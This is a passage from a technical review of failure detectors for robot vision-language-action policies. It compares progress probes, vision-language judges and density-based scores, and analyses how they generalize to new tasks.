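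The combination was less useful on the box-closing failures, which were mostly erratic. STAC alone had a true positive rate of 0.99 and a true negative rate of 0.94, and the vision-language model had 0.77 and 0.91. Sentinel, which combines the two, had 1.00 and 0.87, close to the 1.00 and 0.86 expected if their errors were independent. STAC already caught almost every failure, so the second detector mostly added false alarms, and accuracy fell from 0.96 to 0.91.

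The physical test used ten successful and ten failed attempts to push a chair under a table. STAC caught eight failures, GPT-4o caught nine, and together they caught all ten with one false alarm. The threshold was the 95th percentile of scores from only ten successful rollouts, too few to guarantee a false-alarm rate of 5%. The results are from 2024 and are weak evidence about current vision-language models, but they show why paired detectors should monitor different signs of failure.

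#### FIPER

FIPER (Römer et al., 2025) computes one score by applying random network distillation (RND) to the policy's observation embeddings and another from action-chunk entropy (ACE). It sums each score over a short recent window and raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds at the same time. A new tablecloth may raise the RND score, and a free choice between two routes may raise the ACE score, but neither alone triggers an alarm.

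Requiring both halves to fire before raising an alarm makes the false-alarm rate easier to bound. If each half fires on at most 5% of successful rollouts, so does the combination. If either half could raise an alarm alone, the rate could reach 10%.

Römer and colleagues (2025) tested FIPER with diffusion and flow-matching policies in five simulated and physical environments, and report that it had the highest accuracy and the earliest alarms overall. Because FIPER raises an alarm only when both of its scores exceed their thresholds, the weaker score limits how many failures it can catch. In the 2026 physical tests, ACE caught only 22% of failures, so a rule requiring both scores could not have caught more with those scores and thresholds. Those tests scored RND and ACE separately, without FIPER's windows or time-varying thresholds, so they don't show how FIPER itself would have performed.

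#### VLA-FAIL

*VLA-FAIL* uses the "either" rule to combine its consistency score with the Mahalanobis distance of the policy's last-layer features. In a flow-matching policy, these features depend on the random noise as well as on the observation. The detector computes them from one fixed noise sample so that they change only when the observation does. It measures a separate distance for each future action in the chunk and uses the largest.

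The consistency half worked best when the robot made rapid, jerky movements, as in a task with blocks. The other half, the Mahalanobis distance, was often better when the policy endlessly repeated a failed action or fell back on a default movement that didn't fit the scene, and it tended to raise the alarm earlier.

*VLA-FAIL* argues that only the combination of consistency and Mahalanobis distance is reliable across tasks, but its physical results don't show a gain in accuracy over consistency alone. Over the twelve pairings of policy and task, the area under the precision–recall curve averaged 0.86 for the combination, 0.89 for consistency alone and 0.82 for Mahalanobis distance alone. The benefit was mainly faster detection, and it depended on the policy. On LIBERO-Plus, adding Mahalanobis distance to consistency improved X-VLA's score on a measure that penalizes late and mistaken alarms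 from 0.27 to 0.18, but left π0.5's about the same (0.46 and 0.47).

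## The case for monitoring progress on the task

A policy can keep producing steady plans while the arm is stalled, so an action monitor may not raise an alarm when the arm presses a nut against the side of the peg. A progress monitor could detect this failure because the nut is no longer getting closer to its place. The argument for monitoring progress is that a failing robot stops advancing toward its goal, whether a camera moved, an object slipped or the policy never learned the task. A detector that measures progress therefore needs no list of failures, and successful runs are enough to define normal progress.

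Monitoring progress is useful for more than robots that stand still. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* sorts the failures of two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T, by kind. "Stuck or no progress" accounts for only 12% to 30% of them, depending on the policy and the test, but a displaced object or a missed insertion should also hold up the task. The case for monitoring progress is weakest when the robot does the wrong thing at a normal pace. The arm went for the wrong target in 9% to 14% of failures in simulation, though in none on the physical robot.

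### Reading progress from the policy

Bhardwaj and colleagues looked for a measure of progress inside the policy itself. They ran π0.5 on recorded demonstrations from VLABench and saved its embeddings at every step. For a demonstration of $T$ steps, they labelled step $t$ with the share of the time that remained:

$$\tau_t = 1 - \frac{t}{T}.$$

The label falls from 1 at the start to 0 at the end, and a program can compute it without human help. The researchers then fitted a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding $z_t$:

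$$\hat{\tau}_t = w^\top z_t + b.$$

A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the embedding's values, so if it predicts the label accurately, the embedding already holds that information in a simple form. A probe on the first layer of the policy's language model explained 95% of the variation in the label.

The detector compares this reading with the time that should remain. If successful runs of the task last $\bar{T}$ steps on average, the failure score is the residual

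$$s_t = \hat{\tau}_t - \Big(1 - \frac{t}{\bar{T}}\Big).$$

Suppose $\bar{T}$ is 100 steps and the threshold is 0.2. A robot works on schedule for 30 steps and then stalls, so the reading stays at 0.7. By step 50 the expected value has fallen to 0.5 and the residual is 0.2, so the alarm goes off just after. If a robot was on schedule before it stalled, the alarm always goes off about 20 steps after the stall.

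Suppose a healthy run needs 150 steps, perhaps because the nut is further away. A perfect probe outputs $1 - t/150$, so the residual is $t/100 - t/150 = t/300$. It passes 0.2 just after step 60, when the robot is 40% of the way through a healthy run.

| Run | Reading | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls at step 30 | Stays at 0.7 | Just after step 50 |
| Stalls at step 90 | Stays at 0.1 | Just after step 110 |
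| Healthy, needs 110 steps | $1 - t/110$ | None |
| Healthy, needs 150 steps | $1 - t/150$ | Just after step 60 (false alarm) |

With a perfect probe and these settings, the detector flags every successful run that takes more than 120 steps, so it suits tasks whose duration varies little.

### How well the probe worked

Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the detector on six VLABench tasks. They collected 300 normal rollouts and 3,600 in which they corrupted the camera images with random noise, shifted colours, blur or black squares. The corruption began a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, and the policy kept running on the corrupted images until the rollout ended. Each combination of task, corruption and starting point had 50 rollouts. The table shows the probe's AUROC when they scored each new prediction by the policy and when they took the highest score in each rollout.

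| Test | Each prediction | Whole rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Seen tasks | 0.796 | 0.910 |
| Unseen tasks | 0.833 | 0.851 |
| Unseen corruptions | 0.871 | 0.960 |

The task figures are averages over all 20 ways of dividing six tasks into three for training and three for testing. Every corruption is new to the probe, because it trains only on normal runs. The detector also needs a task's expected length, which is a problem for unseen tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues assume that an engineer knows this length or can easily estimate it, but for a truly new task that would require some successful runs.

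When the researchers scored single predictions, the AUROC was 0.994 for blur and 0.938 for noise, but 0.802 for black squares and 0.750 for shifted colours. They suggest that the last two leave enough of the scene visible for the policy to keep advancing. If so, a low score may be appropriate, since a robot that works well under odd colours needs no alarm. The paper doesn't make clear whether the positive cases are all the corrupted rollouts or only the failed ones, so it is uncertain whether a low score counts as an error.

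### The clock inside the detector

The residual includes the elapsed time $t$, so the detector partly measures how long a run has lasted. In the example above, any run that lasts beyond step 120 triggers the alarm as long as the probe's output is zero or more. Even a broken probe that always returned the same number would give longer rollouts higher scores, so a high AUROC for whole rollouts could be due in large part to differences in their length.

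The obvious control is a detector that uses the score $t/\bar{T}$ and no probe. The paper's appendix doesn't include this control, but it reports two others. In one, probes trained on shuffled progress labels did much worse than probes trained on the true labels. In the other, a linear probe trained on the raw observations instead of the embeddings gave values far outside the range from 0 to 1 on new episodes of the same task. Both results support the claim that the embeddings hold information about progress, but they don't measure how much the probe adds to elapsed time alone.

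The results on new tasks give some reason to suspect that the detector relies on elapsed time. In a separate test on all ten VLABench tasks, probes trained on three tasks explained on average only about 37% of the variation in progress on the others, yet the detector had an AUROC above 0.83 on unseen tasks. Elapsed time can be measured the same way on any task, which could explain why the detector transferred better than the probes.

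*Progress Probes $P^2$*, a later paper by the same first authors, provides counterevidence. It fits the same kind of probe to four sets of embeddings and combines each probe's progress estimate with the same expected schedule. The AUROC was 0.93 with embeddings from π0.5 and 0.88 with those from PaliGemma, the vision-language model on which π0.5 is built. With embeddings from Robometer, a vision-language model trained to estimate progress from robot videos, it was 0.61 before further training on the test tasks and 0.81 after. Since the schedule didn't change, the progress estimate clearly affects the result. But a poor estimate can make the detector worse than the schedule alone, so the comparison doesn't establish that a good estimate makes it better.

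A detector that relies on the robot falling behind schedule also has trouble with early failures. At a false-alarm rate of 5% in simulation, the later version caught none of the failures in the first quarter of the episode, 19% by halfway and 64% by the end. When it detected a failure, the alarm came on average 60% of the way through the episode.

### Time is not the same as progress

If a person pauses for two seconds during a demonstration, the label keeps falling even though the task has not advanced. Bhardwaj and colleagues acknowledge that their definition mixes elapsed time with real completion.

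The researchers also found that the original probe's reading barely changed when they replaced the fruit named in the instruction with another one on the table. The policy had still reached for the original fruit after the same kind of swap, so this probe would probably show smooth progress towards the wrong goal. They trained another probe on a deeper layer, using swapped instructions labelled as no progress. Its reading stayed near 1 after a swap, but it accounted for only 33% of the variation in normal progress. They regard this as partial evidence that the policy represents more than time. This evidence doesn't apply to their detector, which uses the first-layer probe.

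How much this matters depends on the task. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave policies the instruction for one task in the scene of another. In LIBERO-Goal, a suite of simulated tasks, π0.5's success depended entirely on the instruction. On tasks like these, a monitor that ignores language cannot detect whether the robot is making progress on the task it was given.

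Labels based on events can separate progress from time. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives each stage of a task a fixed share of the total and lowers the target during mistakes. Suppose a stage takes progress from 0.25 to 0.50 over 100 frames, and the robot makes a 20-frame mistake when progress stands at 0.40. The target falls to 0.35 at the same rate it had been rising, then climbs faster to reach 0.50 when the stage ends. In a test on a task with medicine bottles, where 25 of 120 episodes contained mistakes, the model's estimates were off by an average of 3.3 points out of 100. This method takes more annotation than the probe, and within a stage the target still rises with time. All the episodes ended in success, so the test measures how well the model follows setbacks and recoveries, not how well it predicts failure.

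Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, use milestones to decide when a failure began. If a rollout never reaches the stage of holding the bowl, they find the step by which a fixed share of successful runs had reached it. They mark the failure as starting at that step, or at the robot's last drop if that came earlier. This rule still uses time, but ties it to a visible event that should have happened by then.

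### On a physical robot

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured only policies from the π0 family, all in simulation. *Progress Probes $P^2$* adds a Franka arm but still tests only π0.5. The researchers trained the probe on 360 demonstrations of six tasks and tested it on 20 rollouts per task, half of them failures. They marked the start of each failure by hand and counted every later step as failing, which again favours a score that grows with time.

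For individual steps, the AUROC was 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy, 0.87 for stacking blocks and only 0.26, far below chance, for pouring coffee beans into a bowl without spilling. The researchers point out that a spill can occur by chance during ordinary movements and covers little of the image. The arm can also spill beans and still finish pouring on time. When they left this task out of the probe's training, its AUROC rose to 0.84. Removing relevant data is unlikely to have improved the probe that much, so both figures are probably unreliable with only 20 rollouts.

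The paper reports that the probe averages 0.78 over the six tasks, the highest of any detector it tested. But the mean of the probe's six task figures is 0.72, and the same calculation gives 0.76 for the density-based score logpZO. The physical results support the probe on several tasks, but they do not show that it outperforms other detectors in general.

### An outside judge

A vision-language model can also assess progress from video. It does not depend on the policy's embeddings, so the same model could in principle work with any robot, and it can compare the scene with the written instruction. Sentinel used such a model to detect stalled robots whose movements looked consistent.

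*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how reliably these models can tell success from failure. It compiled 2,197 attempts from fourteen public sources, twelve with physical robots and two simulated, and used each source's outcome labels. Three quarters of the failures happened naturally while a policy or a person controlled the robot. Most of the rest were staged or created by altering a recording. Each model received the instruction and a recording of the finished attempt, and had to answer whether the task had succeeded.

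The comparison covers six general vision-language models, two models trained for robot work, and five models specialised in detecting robot failures. The table gives balanced accuracy averaged over the thirteen sources that contain both successes and failures, and separately for contact-rich assembly.

| Model | Kind | All sources | Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.60 |
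| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | General | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | General | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Guardian | Failure detection | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| RoboReward-8B | Failure detection | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0 | Robot work | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| ViFailback-8B | Failure detection | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| HY-Embodied-0.5 | Robot work | 0.54 | 0.50 |
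| Qwen3-VL-2B | General | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| RoboFAC-7B | Failure detection | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | Failure detection | 0.50 | 0.49 |

Every specialised detector did worse than every general model except the smallest. Size and model family could explain some of this, so the researchers also compared each specialised detector with the general model it was trained from. All five scored lower than their starting models, two by less than 0.01 and the others by 0.04 to 0.09. Guardian came close to its starting model only because it did well on two sources from its own developers. Without those, it scored 0.596 and its starting model 0.639.

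RoboFAC-7B shows how an unbalanced test can make a nearly useless detector look accurate. Its developers reported 80.6% accuracy on a set in which 960 of 1,204 attempts were failures. Answering "failure" every time would score 79.7% on that set. On 30 failures and 30 successes from the same source, the model caught every failure but recognized only two successes, for a balanced accuracy of 0.53.

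### What a camera cannot settle

The general models did best when success depended on which object had moved and where, and badly when it depended on contact. A peg that stops just short of its hole may differ from a fully inserted one by only a few dozen pixels in the image. In the assembly recordings, no model in the main comparison exceeded 0.60, even with three camera views, and a majority vote of the three best models reached only 0.55.

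When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to answer "success". In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, but Gemma-4-31B wrote in its reasoning that the apple was inside the bowl. The model's reasoning was longer before wrong answers, averaging 1,868 characters, than before right ones, averaging 1,464. Navasardyan and colleagues inspected only a small share of the errors by hand, without a fixed protocol, so their account of the causes is tentative.

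Cropping the recording to the region that would settle the outcome, as selected by Gemini 3 Flash, helped slightly. When the model was asked again with the cropped recording, mean balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 answers but introduced 160 new errors. On assembly, the best version of this approach reached 0.65, using Gemma-4-31B as the judge and blacking out the rest of the image. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025, and newer models may do better, but they cannot recover details that the camera never captured. Four of the sources also recorded force or sound, which the test did not use.

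### Judging a run before it ends

FailBench tests how well models judge completed attempts, so its scores don't measure how well a model would work as an alarm during a run. Halfway through a healthy run, the nut is not yet on the peg, so the correct answer to "Did the task succeed?" is no. A model used as an alarm would instead have to judge whether the robot is still on course, without the final frames that could settle the question. The cropping method would also need to change, because it chooses the region from four frames spread over the whole attempt.

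*Progress Probes $P^2$* shows that failure detection can depend heavily on whether a monitor estimates progress or success. The paper monitored the simulated rollouts with Robometer, which has a separate output for each. Robometer's developers intended the success output mainly for the end of an attempt. For whole rollouts, the progress output had an AUROC of 0.779, which rose to 0.922 after further training on successes and failures. The success output stayed near chance, at 0.514 before this training and 0.505 after it.

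Checking a run repeatedly also makes a false alarm more likely. If a judge wrongly reports trouble in 5% of checks on healthy runs and its errors are independent, checking each run ten times will interrupt about 40% of healthy runs.

Checking less often reduces this problem but delays the alarm, and large models are already slow. Robometer took about 550 milliseconds per assessment, while the linear probe took 0.026 milliseconds. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, warns that the collision a monitor should prevent may happen during the diagnosis. Slow models are better suited to detecting stalls or to assessing an attempt at its end, when the robot must decide whether to try again. They could also label rollouts for training a faster detector, but at the best balanced accuracy on FailBench, nearly a quarter of the labels in a balanced set would be wrong.

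## Do density models mistake new tasks for failures?

A density-based detector needs no labels and no slow outside judge, but two research groups claim that it transfers poorly to new tasks. *SAFE* reports that RND and logpZO, the best-performing scores in Xu and colleagues' single-task tests, overfit to the training tasks when one detector covers many tasks. Bhardwaj and colleagues write that density-based detectors "memorize the training-task distribution". If they are right, a household robot with such a detector would stop whenever someone gave it a new task, even one it could do.

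The more plausible reading of "memorize" is that the detector learns to recognize rollouts that resemble the training tasks, when the engineer wanted it to recognize rollouts that are going well. It then treats anything unlike the training tasks as abnormal. "Memorize" can hardly mean recall of single rollouts, because the Mahalanobis distance keeps only a mean and a covariance matrix, not individual examples. A detector that had merely stored its examples would also do badly on new rollouts of the training tasks, but density scores do well on them. In SAFE's simulated tests, the Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.803 on such rollouts, only slightly below the two supervised versions.

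### How a new task gets a high score

Suppose an embedding has two numbers. The first depends on which task the robot is doing, and the second on how badly the run is going. The detector trains on successful runs of one task, which scatter around (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. Its failure score is the distance from (0, 0), which here equals the Mahalanobis distance.

| Run | Typical embedding | Failure score |
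|---|---|---|
| Old task, success | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Old task, failure | (0, 3) | 3 |
| New task, success | (6, 0) | 6 |
| New task, failure | (6, 3) | 6.7 |

A success at the new task scores twice as high as a failure at the old one. If successes and failures at both tasks scatter equally widely, a threshold of 2.45 wrongly flags 5% of successes at the old task and catches about 77% of its failures. On the new task, the same threshold flags practically every run, so balanced accuracy is 0.5.

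Within the new task, failures are still farther away than successes, at 6.7 versus 6, but the margin shrinks from 3 to 0.7. This is because a step at right angles adds little to the distance when a point is already far away in one direction. With the scatter included, the AUROC within a task falls from 0.95 to 0.69. A new threshold can therefore stop the false alarms, but it cannot restore the separation between successes and failures.

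Real embeddings have thousands of dimensions, and a few training tasks cover only a few of the ways tasks can differ. The average embeddings of three tasks lie in a single plane, so they differ from one another in only two directions. A fourth task will usually differ in other directions too. The Mahalanobis distance magnifies differences in directions where the training data hardly varied, so even a small difference there can produce a large score.

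### Ranking on new tasks

The table gives AUROC results from *SAFE*, first on seen tasks and then on unseen ones. The LIBERO column averages the results for three policies, and the simulation column averages those three results with those from SimplerEnv. Nearest neighbour here uses cosine distance, which compares the directions of two embeddings and ignores their lengths.

| Detector | LIBERO-10 | SimplerEnv | All simulation | Physical robot |
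|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.776 → 0.723 | 0.884 → 0.528 | 0.803 → 0.675 | 0.755 → 0.539 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.783 → 0.748 | 0.902 → 0.713 | 0.813 → 0.739 | 0.802 → 0.595 |
| logpZO | 0.766 → 0.697 | 0.888 → 0.747 | 0.797 → 0.710 | 0.644 → 0.522 |
| RND | 0.711 → 0.660 | 0.851 → 0.659 | 0.746 → 0.660 | 0.620 → 0.458 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.801 → 0.760 | 0.889 → 0.801 | 0.823 → 0.770 | 0.773 → 0.587 |
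| SAFE, MLP | 0.787 → 0.757 | 0.895 → 0.848 | 0.814 → 0.780 | 0.868 → 0.642 |

In simulation, performance fell on unseen tasks by 0.07 to 0.13 for the four density scores, and by 0.03 and 0.05 for the two supervised detectors. These drops were not simply due to the unseen tasks being harder to judge. In the same tests, seven scores based on the policy's actions averaged 0.67 on seen tasks and 0.68 on unseen ones, and these scores need no training, so they cannot favour the seen tasks.

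However, much of the gap between density-based and supervised detectors comes from SimplerEnv. On LIBERO-10, nearest neighbour's score fell by 0.035 on new tasks, about as much as the supervised detectors' scores. With π0-FAST, the scores of logpZO and the supervised LSTM both fell by 0.085. On the physical robot, the MLP's score fell by 0.226 and the Mahalanobis distance's by 0.216, although the MLP remained more accurate. If "memorizing the training tasks" means doing much worse on new ones, SAFE's own MLP did so on the physical robot too.

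SimplerEnv had the fewest training tasks. The researchers trained each detector on three tasks for one robot and tested it on a fourth, whereas LIBERO-10 had seven training tasks. This fits the argument about directions, but the physical robot had ten training tasks and showed a similar loss. The variety of the tasks probably matters as well as their number.

The Mahalanobis result on SimplerEnv also varies widely across the random splits. The AUROC averages 0.528 with a standard deviation of 0.32, so it must have been below 0.4 on at least one split. There, the detector tended to score successes higher than failures. Distance from successful data alone would not reverse the order in the two-number example, so something else must have contributed.

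One candidate is the failure data. *SAFE* gave its density baselines failed rollouts as well as successful ones, to match what its own detector received. For the distance methods, the score was

$$s_t = d(e_t, E_{\text{succ}}) - d(e_t, E_{\text{fail}}),$$

where $E_{\text{succ}}$ and $E_{\text{fail}}$ are the stored embeddings of successful and failed rollouts. For RND and logpZO, the researchers trained one model on successes and another on failures, and subtracted the second score from the first. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* likewise extended its density baselines with failures. Neither paper therefore tests the detector that Xu and colleagues proposed, which learns from successes only.

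Subtraction should help if failures look alike across tasks. In the two-number example, suppose the old failures are stored around (0, 3). A success at the new task then scores $6 - 6.7 = -0.7$, and a failure scores $6.7 - 6 = 0.7$. A threshold of 0 separates the two on both tasks because the distance due to the task cancels out.

Training on failures from one task can also make a detector worse on another. In a picking task, closed fingers with nothing between them usually indicate a failure, but a robot that has just pushed a drawer shut may also have closed fingers. If all the failures in the training data come from picking, the detector may rate successful drawer runs as closer to failure than unsuccessful ones. One of the two SimplerEnv robots had to open and close drawers as well as move objects, so such a reversal is possible, though *SAFE* does not examine the cause.

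Bhardwaj and colleagues come closer to testing a model of normal data alone, although their description does not make fully clear whether the density detectors also received corrupted rollouts. They trained the detectors on three VLABench tasks and tested them on three others. The policy had learned all six tasks, so a fall in accuracy on the unseen three cannot be due to the policy's unfamiliarity with them.

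| Detector | Each prediction, seen → unseen | Whole rollout, seen → unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.986 → 0.859 | 0.775 → 0.719 |
| VAE | 0.859 → 0.796 | 0.782 → 0.778 |
| Progress probe | 0.796 → 0.833 | 0.910 → 0.851 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.827 → 0.849 | 0.836 → 0.838 |
| SAFE, MLP | 0.917 → 0.935 | 0.904 → 0.917 |

The fall from 0.986 to 0.859 is the clearest evidence that density models mistake new tasks for failures. Within single tasks, the fall was largest for adding a condiment to a dish (0.976 to 0.761) and smallest for putting a toy in a box (0.996 to 0.934). The average within-task AUROC across the six tasks fell from 0.994 to 0.885, nearly as much as when the researchers pooled the tasks. Most of the loss therefore occurred inside each new task, as in the two-number example, and not because some tasks had higher scores than others.

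The Mahalanobis distance still has an AUROC of 0.859 on new tasks, so "memorize" is too strong a word. On single predictions, it remained slightly better than the progress probe and SAFE's LSTM. The labels for single predictions appear to mark corrupted images rather than failures, so the drop shows that the detector became worse at detecting corruption, such as blur, in unfamiliar tasks. For whole rollouts, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell by 0.056 and that of the VAE by only 0.004, but both were already mediocre on the training tasks.

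### Old thresholds on new tasks

AUROC does not measure whether a threshold set on the old tasks still works on new ones. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* measured balanced accuracy using conformal bands calibrated on seen tasks, which is closer to how an engineer would use a detector. For π0 on LIBERO-10, the balanced accuracy of the Mahalanobis detector fell from 0.788 on seen tasks to 0.634 on unseen ones. In SAFE's test of the same policy on the same benchmark, the detector's AUROC fell only from 0.771 to 0.743. The two tests used different embeddings and splits, but the contrast matches what the two-number example predicts when the detector's ranking stays mostly correct on new tasks but the old threshold no longer works.

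The published figures also make it possible to estimate how many of the errors were false alarms. The paper reports a weighted accuracy, $\beta \cdot \mathrm{TNR} + (1-\beta) \cdot \mathrm{TPR}$, where $\beta$ is the share of rollouts that succeed. (Xu and colleagues attach these weights the other way round.) Subtracting balanced accuracy from weighted accuracy and rearranging gives

$$\mathrm{TNR} - \mathrm{TPR} = \frac{\text{weighted accuracy} - \text{balanced accuracy}}{\beta - 1/2}.$$

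Balanced accuracy gives the sum of the two rates, so each can be calculated. The policy π0 succeeded in 84.2% of its rollouts. If that share was about the same on seen and unseen tasks, the approximate rates are as follows.

| Detector | TPR, seen | TNR, seen | TPR, unseen | TNR, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| logpZO | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| RND | 0.59 | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
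| Nearest neighbour | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| SAFE, MLP | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.93 |

The permitted false-alarm rates averaged 20%, so the true negative rate should have been at least about 80%. On new tasks, the Mahalanobis distance flagged roughly 55% of successful rollouts, a clear case of a density model mistaking new tasks for failures. But SAFE's LSTM, which learned from outcome labels, also flagged about half of them. Training on labels doesn't guarantee scores that stay consistent across tasks, although the MLP and Hide-and-Seek came much closer to this.

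*SAFE* likewise reports that no baseline kept to the intended false-alarm rate in every setting when the researchers moved from seen to unseen tasks.

Nearest neighbour had the opposite problem, hardly ever raising an alarm on seen tasks. On unseen tasks it caught more failures but also raised more false alarms, and its balanced accuracy rose from 0.580 to 0.623. The rise was even larger for the policy π0.5 on VLABench.

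| Detector, π0.5 on VLABench | Balanced accuracy, seen | Balanced accuracy, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 0.535 | 0.704 |
| logpZO | 0.618 | 0.674 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.637 | 0.611 |
| RND | 0.628 | 0.551 |
| SAFE, MLP | 0.788 | 0.641 |
| Hide-and-Seek | 0.856 | 0.713 |

Nearest neighbour did better on new tasks than on seen ones, which should not happen if it had memorized its training tasks. Its threshold was probably too high for the seen tasks. Its weighted accuracy on them was only 0.384, in a test where failures outnumbered successes. If about 30% of those rollouts succeeded (the policy's overall success rate was 40%), the figures fit a detector that caught 16% of failures and raised no alarm on 91% of successes.

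Suppose scores peak between 1 and 3 in successful runs of the old tasks and between 3 and 5 in failed runs, and the alarm threshold is 6. The detector never raises an alarm, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. If a new task adds 2 to every score, half the failures cross the threshold and no successes do, which raises balanced accuracy to 0.75. If it adds 5 instead, every run crosses the threshold and balanced accuracy is 0.5 again. An upward shift in scores, which causes false alarms in other cases, can therefore improve a detector by luck if its threshold was too high.

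Chance may also explain some of the increase. Each figure is an average over three splits, and logpZO's rise of 0.056 is smaller than the standard deviation of its result on seen tasks (0.067). Nearest neighbour's rise of 0.169 is too large to attribute to chance on the same grounds.

In these results, the size of the drop from old tasks to new ones is a poor basis for choosing a detector, because a score that is nearly useless on old tasks cannot get much worse. On the physical robot's cube tasks, the Mahalanobis distance barely changed (0.683 to 0.681), while SAFE's MLP dropped from 0.992 to 0.797 and was still the better detector.

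### Choosing an embedding

Because the numbers that encode the task cause the trouble, an engineer might look for an embedding in which they matter less. *Act, Think or Abstain* (Izzo, Bardaro and Matteucci, 2026) compares embeddings from the vision-language models inside two VLAs, π0 and the smaller SmolVLA. Its system uses only the first time step to choose whether to act, reason further about the scene or refuse the task.

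They reduced each embedding to 64 numbers and fitted a Gaussian mixture with three components. The score is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest component. A small network trained on rollout outcomes then turns the score into one of the three decisions. The table gives macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each decision and averages over the three.

| Input to the decision network | SmolVLA | π0 |
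|---|---|---|
| Density score, instruction only | 0.548 | 0.550 |
| Nearest-neighbour score, images only | 0.739 | 0.746 |
| Density score, images only | 0.843 | 0.859 |
| Density score, images and instruction together | 0.858 | 0.875 |
| All four scores | 0.714 | 0.733 |
| The embedding itself, no density score | 0.623 | 0.628 |

Most of the useful information came from the images, and the instruction added a little when the researchers joined the two embeddings before fitting the density. The instruction alone did badly because the training set repeats a small number of sentences. Izzo and colleagues left text out of their nearest-neighbour score for the same reason, since slight changes in wording produced extreme distances. A new instruction is an almost pure case of the mechanism in the two-number example, because it changes the task coordinate but gives no information about how well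 the robot will do.

The researchers had too few real examples for the middle decision, so they created artificial ones by mixing the features of successful and failed rollouts. The score therefore partly reflects how well the system recognizes these mixtures. The network that took the embedding as direct input found only 10.5% of the middle cases on SmolVLA, which explains much of its low score.

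The same paper compared its system with logpZO and SAFE's MLP, with π0 as the policy. On ordinary LIBERO, balanced accuracy was 0.837 for its own system, 0.763 for SAFE and 0.656 for logpZO. On LIBERO-PRO, which changes the objects, positions, wording, tasks or surroundings, the scores rose to 0.936, 0.895 and 0.754, though none of the detectors had trained on the altered tasks. This is probably because π0 succeeded in at most 7% of attempts with changed positions and at most 20% with changed tasks, so a detector that treats every such input as a failure is usually right. High accuracy on LIBERO-PRO is therefore weak evidence that a detector can recognize success at a new task.

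The choice of distance can also matter. In SAFE's tests with OpenVLA, the nearest-neighbour detector had an AUROC of 0.552 on unseen tasks with Euclidean distance and 0.695 with cosine distance. Perhaps the length of OpenVLA's embeddings, which cosine distance ignores, differs between tasks for reasons unrelated to success. However, the two distances gave almost equal results with π0-FAST and π0.

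A policy's network learns to predict actions, so an embedding that ignores the task may also discard other information that the demonstrations did not require. If that includes the feature that makes an input unfamiliar, a density model fitted to the embedding cannot recover it.

Bhardwaj and colleagues left the instruction unchanged but swapped the positions of the named fruit and another fruit on the table. The policy grasped the right fruit in only 3 of 18 episodes and otherwise reached for the place where the fruit had been. The policy had memorized a layout. A density detector that reads the policy's embeddings may score the scene as familiar even as the arm goes to the wrong place.

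The information may still be available in another layer. The researchers trained a linear probe at each layer of the policy's language model to respond differently to the original instruction and one that named another object. The responses barely differed in the first five layers. A difference appeared around layer 5 or 6, remained through the middle layers and declined at the last layer. A detector for wrong-object failures should probably read a middle layer, though this experiment tested a progress probe, not density scores.

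### More training tasks or a new threshold

Another remedy is to train the density model on successes from many tasks. Suppose the training set in the two-number example contained tasks at 0 and 12 on the first axis. With a single covariance matrix, the space between them would count as normal, so a success at 6 would score 0 and a failure would score 3. The Mahalanobis distance doesn't account for gaps, which helps here but is a weakness when the demonstrations take two routes around an obstacle. A nearest-neighbour detector would still treat the new task as far from the training data.

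None of these papers measured how a density detector improves with the number of training tasks. The closest evidence comes from the progress probe of Bhardwaj and colleagues. On unseen tasks, it explained on average about 5% of the variation in progress after training on one task and 37% after training on three. The average then levelled off, but the best combinations of training tasks kept improving, reaching about 85% with eight tasks. The choice of tasks may therefore matter as much as the number. More rollouts of the same tasks help less. The combined score of Izzo and colleagues reached a macro F1 of 0.83 with 5% of the training data and gained little after that.

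Broader training data also make some failures harder to detect. If the training set includes successful runs of fetching pears and of fetching apples, a run in which the robot picks up the apple when told to fetch the pear looks like a normal apple run. The detector can catch this failure only if its embedding relates the instruction to what the robot is doing.

An engineer can instead recalibrate the detector for each new task. In the two-number example, a threshold of about 7.7 would cut false alarms on the new task to 5%. But the detector would then catch only about 17% of the failures, compared with 77% on the old task, because the scores of successes and failures overlap so much. Adding the new task's successes to the density model would raise the detection rate back to 77%, but it requires two sets of successful rollouts, one to fit the model and another to set the threshold.

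Calibrating a detector for each task takes more attempts when the policy succeeds less often. A false-alarm rate of 5% requires 19 successful rollouts. VLAs succeeded on 30% to 60% of their attempts at new tasks, so an engineer would need about 63 attempts at the lower rate and 32 at the higher one. At the lower rate, about 44 of the attempts would fail, and she could use those rollouts to train a supervised detector for the same task.

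## Does an unfamiliar scene mean the robot will fail?

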